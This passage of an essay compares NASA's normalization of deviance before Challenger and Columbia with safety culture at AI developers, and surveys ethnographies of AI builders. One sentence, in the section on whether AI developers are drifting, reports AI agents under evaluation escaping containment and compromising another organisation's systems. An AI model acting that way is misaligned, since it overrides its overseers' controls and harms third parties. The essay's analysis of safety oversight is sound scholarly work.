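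He was struck by how many of the people building the models were still students. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and that Google's interns may be kept away from the real work. In China, Xu adds, internships last a year or two, and interns get full access to data and computing power. Traweek's physicists trained for years before anyone trusted them with a major decision, but the Chinese labs suggest that not every field this difficult needs such long training first.

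They gave Xu practical reasons for the arrangement. They think the field is too new for seniority to count for much, and universities have so few chips that professors are glad to send their students to a company. Neither reason is particular to China. If American universities are just as short of chips, these reasons don't explain why American companies don't do the same.

Lambert also thinks Chinese researchers have less ego, and that this helps. Building a model means dropping some people's brilliant work for the sake of the whole, which is easier when they don't fight for it. The researchers he met saw their job as building the best model, and few had developed views on the social risks of AI.

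This last observation bears on whether the work requires belief in a mission, or whether such belief is only common in the companies where outsiders have noticed it. Lambert considers the Chinese and American labs largely similar in their models and ingredients. If people who seldom discuss AI's effect on humanity can build such models, the technical work probably doesn't require that belief. But he also describes the Chinese labs as ideal fast followers, and it may take less conviction to repeat what another company has already shown to be possible.

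Lambert first attributed the researchers' silence to humility. On May 7 he corrected the post, writing that he had misattributed it and that the researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Xu thinks they see little point in worrying about safety because they regard it as the government's job and have few ways to influence policy. Both explanations would also fit researchers who have strong opinions but don't share them with foreign visitors.

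A reader who said he worked at one of the labs replied that their rivalry was real, and that people probably had not wanted to show it to a visitor. Nobody can check who he is, but his point is plausible. Lambert's group visited six organisations in Beijing in 36 hours. Xu recalls conference rooms so large that the visitors looked like foreign dignitaries, and one researcher who felt obliged to entertain them for two days while running a fever.

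How Lambert learned about the labs also biases the comparison of egos. He knows the American ones partly through years of gossip, including heavy rumours that internal politics brought down the team behind Meta's Llama models, and the Chinese ones mostly through conversations with hosts. Traweek's physicists would have recognised the problem, since they kept their most interesting news for people they knew well. Even if the two countries' labs were equally quarrelsome, an American who learned about them in this way would come home thinking the Chinese ones were calmer.

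Lambert has one advantage over Traweek because he builds language models himself and can tell when a technical answer makes sense. But Traweek spent years in the field, so unlike someone on a tour, she could hear a physicist praise teamwork and later see whom his group promoted. She also stayed at KEK long enough for her hosts to find a use for her, and for her to realise that when they switched to English, they were often about to talk about their bosses.

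## How NASA came to treat a known fault as acceptable

When Traweek's physicists at SLAC saw an odd signal, they could change the suspect part of the detector and look again. Engineers on NASA's space shuttle could inspect the booster rockets only after ships brought them back from the Atlantic. After 14 of the shuttle's 24 flights between April 1981 and mid-January 1986, the engineers found that hot gas had reached rubber seals it should never have touched. They measured the damage, explained it and went on flying. On January 28, 1986, a seal failed on Challenger, and all seven people on board died.

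The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) blames managers who kept raising the amount of damage they would accept. Vaughan worked from the same records and came to believe that the managers had made an honest mistake, and that the engineers who later opposed the launch had helped them make it.

### A joint that opened under pressure

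Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with putty in front to keep the burning gas away from them. The backup ring was meant to hold the pressure if the primary ring failed. The joint between the case and the nozzle had a similar pair of rings. Crews assembled the joints between the large segments at the launch site, so engineers called them field joints, and one of these failed on Challenger.

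In 1977 Thiokol pumped a booster case full of water to test its strength. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the joints, but the metal bent apart. If the gap opened far enough, the backup ring could lose contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. Thiokol did not expect the movement to cause significant problems. NASA settled on larger rings and thicker shims, and in 1980 its specialists judged the joint safe.

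The backup ring remained in doubt. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall moved the joint into Criticality 1, the category for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules demanded a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers told the Commission they had still expected the backup ring to work, except in rare cases where the parts fitted badly. Engineers later relied on that expectation when they argued that damage to the primary ring was tolerable.

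### Fourteen flights with damage

Before each launch, Thiokol and NASA held a chain of readiness reviews that began with the contractor and ended at headquarters. In an appendix table, the Rogers Commission compares the damage found after each flight with what reviewers heard about it. The table covers every flight with damage or signs of heat on the O-rings and gives the joint temperature at launch.

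| Flight | Joint temperature | Worst damage | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Field joint, 0.053 inches deep | No mention before 1984 |
| STS-6, April 1983 | 67°F | Heat on both nozzle rings | No mention before 1984 |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Field joint, 0.040 inches | "Acceptable" erosion, with a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 41-C, April 1984 | 63°F | Nozzle, 0.034 inches | Thiokol raised it at the lowest review; headquarters heard nothing |
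| 41-D, August 1984 | 70°F | Nozzle, 0.046 inches; first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Field joint, 0.038 inches; heavy soot; heat on a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, April 1985 | 67°F | Nozzle, 0.068 inches | No mention |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle, 0.171 inches; backup ring, 0.032 inches | Headquarters heard that the problem was "closed" |
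| 51-G, June 1985 | 70°F | Nozzle, 0.023 inches, with soot | No mention |
| 51-F, July 1985 | 81°F | Heat on a nozzle ring | Reviewers noted that there was no damage |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 76°F | Nozzle, 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle, 0.075 inches; soot in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 76°F | Nozzle, 0.039 inches, with soot | Headquarters heard of no anomalies |
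| 61-C, January 1986 | 58°F | Nozzle, 0.011 inches; field joint, 0.004 inches | Headquarters heard of no anomalies |

At first there was no limit on O-ring erosion because nobody had expected any. Thiokol attributed the damage found after STS-2 to holes in the putty and began testing how crews applied it. In February 1984, O-rings in two joints eroded on the same flight, and the company had to say whether the next flight could go ahead.

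Its engineers reasoned that a jet of hot gas comes through a hole in the putty only until it has filled the small space in front of the ring, which limits how deep it can cut. They calculated a maximum depth of 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at about three times the pressure inside the motor. Marshall concluded in its problem log that the erosion was not a constraint on future launches.

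This was proper engineering, with a mechanism, a calculation and a test. It also changed how much erosion counted as bad news. A reviewer who saw 0.046 inches that autumn could note that it was about half the maximum, although three years earlier the acceptable amount had been zero. In that test, a ring had survived 0.005 inches more erosion than the worst the engineers predicted, a margin slightly thicker than a sheet of paper. Later tests raised the survivable amount to 0.125 inches.

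The engineers were also causing some of the damage. Crews checked the rings for leaks by pumping air between them, and the air blew holes in the putty. After they raised the pressure on nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent, and at 200 pounds it reached 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain that each ring could seal, which was a sensible trade as long as they could trust the limit on erosion.

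### The cold flight and the failed limit

On January 24, 1985, the shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected them, found the grease between the rings as black as coal. Soot behind a ring worried him more than a groove in its surface, because it meant the ring had not sealed in time and was burning during the delay.

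Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made this more likely, that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and that the condition was "not desirable but … acceptable". By the time an eighteen-page briefing reached headquarters, it had been cut to one or two charts that didn't mention temperature.

Thiokol then squeezed O-ring material between metal plates and moved the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. A booster builds up pressure in about 0.6 seconds. The effect of cold was alarming, but the results may have been easier to set aside because they also implied that the backup ring was unreliable in ordinary Florida weather, in which the shuttle had flown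 safely many times.

In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from the April 29 flight and found that gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had also eroded the backup ring. The calculation depended on the primary ring sealing, but this one never did. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal status for a serious fault that reviewers have to address before each flight.

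Within a week the engineers had an explanation. The crew had tested this joint at 100 pounds per square inch, and putty can hold that much pressure and hide a faulty ring. From then on, nozzle joints would be tested at 200 pounds. Headquarters heard on July 2 that the matter was closed, and Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's.

The explanation was plausible, but it gave a reason to keep trusting the calculation despite the evidence against it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Boisjoly had made a similar point at the time, writing on July 31 to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the same thing could happen in a field joint. If it did, he wrote, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball",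 and people could die.

By autumn, reviewers were dismissing erosion because it fell within their past experience. That experience now included everything that had already gone wrong, so each bad flight widened the range of results they counted as normal.

Thiokol set up a task force to find a fix. On October 1 one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work. He came to think the company should stop shipping motors. He testified that he told his colleagues on the task force but "not … the right people". In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, although the fix was unfinished. When Rogers asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall listed the problem as closed in its tracking system on January 23, five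 days before the launch. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

### The call on the eve of the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site would fall into the twenties overnight. They asked for a teleconference, which began at 8:45 that evening and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Lund presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

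The Rogers Commission reconstructed the argument from testimony. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rings in October at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew the cold was moving things "away from goodness". Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature rule for the joint, and that Thiokol wanted to invent one the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. By his own account, he asked something like whether they would have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

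The earlier decisions help to explain why Boisjoly's case sounded weak. Since 1984, the accepted way to argue about the seals had been to give a number and the test behind it. Boisjoly had helped to make such arguments, but on January 27 he had photographs of soot and a judgement. The proposed limit of 53°F was also odd. It was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had come back with damage, and no calculation showed that 53°F was safe and 50°F was not.

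Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again to explain the danger, and each stopped when he saw that he was getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. Thiokol read out its new recommendation at about eleven o'clock, and nobody responded when a Marshall manager asked for comments.

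The charts that evening left out available data that would have helped. They compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred across a wide range of temperatures. When the Commission also counted the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

That comparison is imperfect because it covers only field joints, and the twenty warmer flights include one whose boosters sank. If we add the nozzle joints, ten of the nineteen warmer flights that engineers could inspect had damage or heating. All four cold flights also came after crews had raised the leak-test pressure on field joints. Still, among the fifteen flights at the higher pressure, field joints had trouble on all four cold ones and on two of the eleven warm ones. An engineer with a free day could have worked this out, but it would have been much harder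 during an argument by telephone.

Around 11:30 Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the dispute over the seals, because he thought Thiokol had settled it and that it was a matter for his own level of management. Aldrich and the other top officials learned of it only after the accident. The Commission gives the temperature of the joints at launch as 31°F, but the House Committee on Science and Technology (1986) reports that Thiokol later calculated 16°F for the joint that failed.

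### Vaughan's explanation

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. When flights with erosion ended safely, managers concluded that the risk had gone down. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she also saw the case as an example of misconduct when she chose it, and gave up that idea in the thirteenth month of her archival research. She had checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations and concluded that NASA's managers had followed the rules each time. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked Feynman, also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the first flight, NASA had explained in a document that some risk would always remain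 in such an experimental vehicle, and that engineers had to decide before each launch whether they could accept it.

One of the three parts of her explanation concerns the managers and engineers who worked on the boosters. After a flight, they would treat new damage as a possible danger, analyse it, and reclassify it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight then turned their decision into a precedent. As they repeated this sequence, they accepted larger deviations. The group answered each warning with an analysis that most of its members believed, so nobody had to ignore one.

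The engineers kept going because of what Vaughan calls the culture of production, the wider norms of schedule, cost and engineering practice. Engineers learn in training and at work that every design is a compromise and that stopping a programme takes a strong reason. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints because a booster with a failed parachute sank and cost money, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

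Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to explain why outsiders who could have intervened didn't. She means that the division of labour and reporting lines kept people who needed to know how serious the problem was from finding out, without anyone having to hide it. For example, a day of argument at the lowest level of review was cut to ten minutes at the highest. Similarly, Aldrich told the Commission that NASA logged anomalies after every flight so that his office could follow them, but the booster project no longer classified erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log.

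The theory that managers knowingly gambled is hard to reconcile with what the engineers did. Those who opposed the launch on January 27 had produced the charts that justified earlier launches. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the temperatures NASA had already experienced. If managers had been gambling against expert advice all along, the engineers should have objected to the earlier launches too, and for the most part they didn't. The two accounts also imply different remedies. Replacing reckless managers would do little good if, as Vaughan believes, careful managers in the same position would have made the same decisions.

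### Overruled engineers

The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for arguing that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail whatever their operators do, thought Vaughan had attributed to culture what was a matter of power. In his reading, the managers overrode the engineers because they had the authority to.

He has good evidence in the launch-eve call. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to testimony quoted by the Commission, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said NASA had "directed" the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break in the call. Boisjoly testified that nobody consulted him about the final decision and that he left the room feeling badly defeated.

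Vaughan replies that such testimony came from a selected group. Of the fifteen working engineers on the call, the Commission heard only the seven who had opposed the launch. But Boisjoly also testified that no engineer in the Utah room spoke in favour of launching. Both accounts can be true if some of his colleagues agreed with the managers but kept quiet.

Vaughan's account does include power. She describes how the White House and Congress cut NASA's budget and pushed it to run the shuttle like a business. She also quotes an engineer who wished he had done everything he could to stop the launch, but added that he was not "of that grade structure". Vaughan treats this as deference that engineers learn from their profession, while Perrow could treat it as a plain description of rank. The difference matters for what NASA should have changed, because a right to veto launches would have helped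 the engineer if rank kept him quiet, but he might never have used it if he had learned not to challenge his superiors.

The same engineers had earlier caused a two-month launch delay, so they could stop a flight when the group accepted their reasons. This favours Vaughan's account of the years up to 1985. But on the night before the launch, four managers approved it over the engineers' objections, and that decision is hard to describe without discussing power.

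Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Most offered only minor corrections, and some said it helped them understand what they had done. Boisjoly told her angrily, "You make us sound like puppets."

Some of Vaughan's evidence is also weaker than she suggests. She says the Commission misreported Ray's 1977 memo as calling the booster design unacceptable, when Ray had used the word for the option of making no change. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes the memo correctly, and adds that Ray drafted a memo in 1979 calling Thiokol's position on the joint's adequacy "completely unacceptable". Vaughan also argues that Boisjoly's warning of a catastrophe was a routine label, which NASA attached to more than 700 parts. But he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which no official category required him to say.

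The claim that managers followed the rules also needs qualifying. Vaughan explains that a launch constraint meant an extra review and that a waiver recorded its completion, and Mulloy described them the same way. But under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint was to stand until someone had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. In late 1985, nobody could have concluded that about nozzle erosion. NASA also required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. The managers seem to have followed the rules as people at Marshall had come to understand them. Their conduct still counts as normalization of deviance, and is arguably a better example of it than perfect compliance would be.

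### Reasoning back from a disaster

Anyone who knows that the O-rings failed will notice every document expressing concern about them. Vaughan tried to avoid this hindsight bias by going through the decisions in order and asking what people knew at each point. This keeps her from blaming them for ignoring evidence they did not have, but she still chose the case because it ended in disaster.

NASA accepted anomalies in many other parts of the shuttle, and most of those parts never caused the loss of a shuttle. If engineers followed the same steps for all of them, we can't use those steps to predict which anomaly will kill someone. An organisation that stopped for every unexpected result could not have flown an experimental vehicle. To find out how dangerous the process is, a researcher would have to count the accepted anomalies that turned out to be harmless, which Vaughan did not do.

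Columbia came closer to testing Vaughan's explanation, because she had ended her 1996 book by predicting another accident. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes the accident. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a large piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Engineers asked for satellite images to assess the damage, but managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage would only need repair after landing. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

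Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission. The day after the Columbia accident, the programme manager said of the strikes, "We were comfortable with it." The former booster manager, most likely Mulloy, given his old post, then sent Vaughan an email with the subject line "Déjà Vu All Over Again!" According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a woman wept when she met Vaughan at a NASA lunch and said she couldn't believe they had done it again.

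Almost all the people in charge had changed since 1986, so the Columbia disaster is hard to blame on a few reckless managers. The official investigators agreed with Vaughan about the causes, but she worked for the investigation and wrote a chapter of its report, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. A second shuttle disaster at NASA suggests that the agency had a lasting problem, but it doesn't show how often other organisations have the same problem. Perrow's supporters can also point out that managers again refused what the engineers asked for.

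### Places that catch small anomalies

Vaughan next did fieldwork at four air traffic control facilities in New England, where she could watch people at work, and published it as *Dead Reckoning* in 2021. Controllers have to keep aircraft a set distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically when cruising between airports. They learn to notice small departures from what they expect, such as a plane that turns late, and to correct them within seconds.

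If two planes pass four miles apart without incident, it still counts as a violation, and the required distance stays at five miles. Under the reasoning NASA used for the O-rings, four miles would have become part of the experience base. Air traffic controllers also get far more practice than NASA did with the shuttle. A controller may handle more aircraft in one shift than the shuttle made flights in its first five years, and can see immediately whether a correction worked.

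In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, among them aircraft carriers. In a well-known story from this literature, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers sent the planes in the air to land bases until the crew found it, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony, whereas Ebeling received no such thanks at Thiokol for his complaints about the seals.

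These studies have the opposite selection problem to Vaughan's, because they start from good safety records, which can also come from luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of close calls in the American nuclear forces, which had looked like one of the safest organisations. The air traffic comparison is more convincing because it identifies a specific difference, a standard that stays the same after a lucky escape. The shuttle's engineers could not simply have adopted such a standard, because nobody at Thiokol knew how much erosion a joint could take at 31°F, whereas controllers know what happens when two planes collide.

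### Whether AI developers are drifting

Several companies now build AI systems that they don't fully understand, under pressure to release them quickly. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that these companies are prone to the same drift as NASA. They draw on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and identify four mechanisms:

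- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution.
- Past success gives false assurance about the next decision.
- Structural secrecy keeps safety information from those who could act on it.
- Independent oversight wears away as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

Vaughan's account doesn't treat the erosion of oversight as a separate factor. That idea comes mainly from the Boeing case, in which the company's employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The idea of false assurance is closer to Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette than to Vaughan, who stressed that engineers accepted each flight's damage after analysing it and did not rely on luck alone.

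Some of the paper's claims about AI developers are on the public record. Safety researchers have left several companies and said products were taking priority over safety. The companies write their own safety policies, run many of the tests those policies require and decide whether the results should stop a release. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organisation's systems.

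Barkett and colleagues mostly infer what happens inside AI companies. They write that the burden of proof has shifted there in a way "structurally identical" to what occurred at NASA. We know this happened at NASA from Lund's testimony about a particular evening. For AI companies, the paper cites four works, three of them from 2018 or earlier, before any of these companies had a chatbot to release. None of its evidence comes from observing a release decision. Researchers' departures may be evidence of structural secrecy, in which safety information fails to reach the people in charge, but the information may equally have reached them and left them unconvinced, which would not be structural secrecy.

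The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined, from oil to healthcare. The review covered research that applied the concept of normalization of deviance, so it was likely to find examples and can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical" and accept that the same evidence would fit companies that are learning and adapting. They suggest checking whether a company revises its safety policies in response to new safety information, which would indicate learning, or to competitors' moves, which would indicate drift. They also concede that AI developers talk about their own risks far more than NASA did, but doubt that awareness is enough to prevent drift. Boisjoly's memos give some support to that doubt, since he accurately described the danger six months before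 the launch and it still went ahead.

The paper has no AI counterpart to the O-ring history. Such a history would have to begin with a test result that surprised a company's staff. They would then analyse it and set a limit, and when later models approached or passed the limit, they would explain the results in a way that kept the release on schedule. The Commission could trace this pattern for the boosters because engineers had measured the rings to a thousandth of an inch and NASA had kept the charts from almost every review. The pattern would be much harder to trace for a model's tendency to deceive, which has no agreed unit of measurement, and a company that changes its tests with every new model may leave no series of results to compare.

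## What fieldwork among AI builders has found so far

An observer inside an AI company could write down how staff explain a surprising test result on the day it arrives, even if the company keeps no records like NASA's. Researchers have watched people build AI since the 1980s, but mostly at universities and small organisations.

### Expert systems and the knowledge they missed

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, the daughter of two computer scientists, spent a year from 1987 as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University's Knowledge Systems Laboratory. Her essays were published after her death as *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001). AI researchers at the laboratory and elsewhere were building expert systems, programs that applied a large set of formal rules to a specialist problem such as diagnosing an infection. A "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, got the rules by interviewing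 experts about how they reached their conclusions.

Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's paper for a history of computing course at MIT, summarises her findings. The engineers thought the nature of knowledge was obvious. They believed that experts had it in their heads, novices lacked it, and it consisted of rules that would hold anywhere. They usually let one expert speak for a whole field, and they relied on his account without watching him work.

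Suppose a doctor explains how he diagnoses a disease to an engineer who is building a program to do the same. He lists the tests he orders and what the results mean. He may not mention that he distrusts results from one clinic, or that he asks the nurse how the patient seemed, because he doesn't think of these habits as part of diagnosis. The habits then never become rules in the program, which does well on standard cases but fails abruptly on a slightly unusual one. People in the field called this falling off the knowledge cliff.

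The engineers regarded the cliff as a purely technical problem. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe argues that their own assumptions contributed to it. She noticed that they counted solving problems and writing programs as "work", but not the meetings, messages and machine upkeep that took up much of their day. Because they overlooked so much of their own work, they were unlikely to notice when an expert left out similar parts of theirs.

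Roy thinks the software explains more than the engineers' culture does. A rule-based program can store only rules, so someone who spends all day adding to one will come to think of knowledge as rules. He points out that other AI researchers were already discussing what gets lost when a program represents knowledge. This is similar to Schein's view that what looked like DEC's culture was the culture of young electrical engineers. Roy agrees with Forsythe that the omissions damaged the systems. But if he is right, different software would have changed how the engineers thought, whereas on Forsythe's account they would have kept the same assumptions.

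Today's models learn from huge amounts of text rather than from rules typed in by hand, so Forsythe's findings about interviewing experts are now only of historical interest. But her comparison between what people called work and how they spent their day would be easy to repeat at an AI company. For example, an observer could find out whether researchers treat checking a colleague's safety test as research or as a chore that takes them away from it.

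### Following developers' choices

The sociologist Florian Jaton spent more than two years in a university laboratory that developed image-processing software, and published the study as *The Constitution of Algorithms* in 2021. One group there wanted a program to find the parts of a photograph that catch people's eye. To build and test it, the researchers needed photographs with the right answers marked, which computer scientists call ground truth. They chose the photographs and paid people online to mark them. Before the algorithm existed, these choices had settled what would count as a correct result, and someone who examined only the finished algorithm would miss them.

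Wu (2024) borrowed Jaton's approach for *Capturing the Unobservable in AI Development*. From October to December 2023, he followed the AI team of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats from small and developing states. He visited the team's Belgrade laboratory twice, joined meetings online and interviewed staff. The team was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences, a job human reporters had done before.

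The team first had to decide what a good summary was. A linguist taught them to break a conversation into questions and answers, and a debater taught them to break an answer into key points and supporting facts. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the same annual forum for years, cared only about points that speakers had not made at earlier forums. The team left this for further research. The system also had no way to ask a panellist what he meant, as a reporter might by email. Forsythe had described omissions of this kind thirty years earlier.

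The laboratory's manager was more worried about a chatbot that answered questions by retrieving passages with similar meanings. His example was a passage in which Donald Trump calls for a wall on the southern border. The passage states the official American position only if Trump was president when he said it, and the chatbot couldn't determine that from the passage alone. The manager called this a performance problem. Wu argues that it was also an ethical one, because users could be misled about a country's position, and concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical.

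That conclusion is too broad to help an auditor choose which of many decisions to examine. But the example shows the value of observing in person. An interviewer who asked the manager about ethics might never have heard about the chatbot, because the manager didn't think of it as an ethical matter.

Wu proposes that social scientists working inside AI laboratories keep what he calls ethnographic audit trails. Software already logs each change to a program. The ethnographer would add why people made the change, what else they considered and who had the influence to decide. At a frontier developer, such a log could show who proposed relaxing a safety threshold, what reason they gave and whether anyone objected. Barkett and colleagues lacked this kind of evidence when they compared AI companies to NASA.

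Nobody has tried this at a frontier developer, and Wu acknowledges that the method still needs testing. An ethnographer can't record the background to every line of code, and knowing which changes matter takes experience. Wu also wants the ethnographer to encourage ethical discussion among the developers. This might improve their decisions, but the log would then come from a laboratory that behaves differently from one without an ethnographer.

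His own study had a similar problem. He was a paid intern at the foundation, and he wrote instructions for the summariser based on how he thought panel discussions go. He found that people with more programming skill got more trust and access. His skill let him see things an outsider would have missed, but it also made him one of the people whose choices he was documenting. Traweek had helped physicists with their cables, which gave her much less influence over their results.

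### When everyone supports the cause

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They chose a field where most people are committed to the cause, so commercial pressure, which people often blame when a company's conduct falls short of its principles, is a less convincing explanation. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026 and lasted 30 to 90 minutes each.

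The interviewees disagreed about what the cause required, especially about how to handle personal data. One organisation had built a support chatbot on the assumption that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. It has no accounts, does not collect users' internet addresses and resets after two hours without activity. But an investigator who works with data from the dark web told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that there was no right to privacy where people were being exploited. The investigator wanted to combine as much data as possible, since the worst outcome in that work is to miss a victim.

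Another investigator, asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that some professional settings leave people without a way to talk about certain harms. The investigator may also have been wary of saying something damaging on a recording. Someone who watched investigators choose their indicators could find out whether profiling ever came up. Do-Ngoc and Carmel say that they relied on people's accounts and did not observe the systems being developed.

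Interviewees who recognised a problem often couldn't do much about it. One, who built tools for police and border agencies, objected to classifying only women and children as highly vulnerable, because men would then never qualify. This person designed an alternative, but few people used it. A researcher wanted to spend time with a tool's future users but had no money or mandate to do so, and later lost motivation.

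The study suggests that asking staff at an AI company whether they share its mission would reveal little about how they make decisions. Two people could both want AI to go well but disagree about whether to release a model, because one works on security and the other answers to customers. But 14 interviewees from many organisations are too few to separate the influence of profession from that of employer or personal history. Eleven of them also came through professional connections or referrals from other interviewees.

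### The community around the companies

Many people who work on AI safety belong to a community that spans companies, universities and policy organisations. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They trace many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

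A newcomer to such a community might find an argument on a forum, get career advice from someone who accepts it, and then enter an essay contest whose judges accept it too. These steps are ordinary, and people in most fields learn from those who already agree with one another. But the newcomer could arrive at an AI company with firm beliefs about its mission before any manager has tried to instil them, and an ethnographer who studied only the company might mistake those beliefs for the result of normative control.

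*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites criticisms, including work by Ahmed's group, that these ties made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Bo and colleagues think the field has since taken in broader perspectives. In their survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, those with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on research with human subjects and worked with other disciplines less often.

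Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers, only one of whom worked in industry, and about 71 percent of the survey's respondents were academics, so the results may not describe the staff of AI companies. If technical staff there hold the same view, an ethnographer will have trouble persuading them that field notes are evidence.

Researchers can also study the community through what it publishes. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small, and only one person coded it. Published papers also can't show how much informal checking goes on. Traweek's physicists learned whom to trust mostly by talking to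 each other, and alignment researchers may likewise know which results their colleagues have failed to reproduce.

### How close researchers have come to frontier developers

None of the main studies of AI builders took place inside the frontier companies. Ahmed and colleagues come closest, because the community they describe has members at those companies.

| Study | Setting | Evidence | Closest older study |
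|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe | Academic expert-systems laboratories, 1980s and 1990s | Observation and interviews | Traweek, for her long contact with scientists at work |
| Jaton | University image-processing laboratory, over two years | Observation | Traweek, for her attention to how results are made |
| Wu | AI team at a foundation, three months | Observation, interviews and some coding | Traweek, on a much smaller scale |
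| Ahmed and colleagues | AI safety community | Forums, forecasting, research and prizes | Gusterson, for studying a community beyond the workplace |
| Do-Ngoc and Carmel | Anti-trafficking organisations, five months | 14 interviews | Gusterson's interviews, without his life among the interviewees |

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no long-term academic ethnography inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. One may exist as a book or thesis, or be under way. Deng and colleagues called for such research in their August 2026 review. For now, most evidence about these companies comes from more distant methods.

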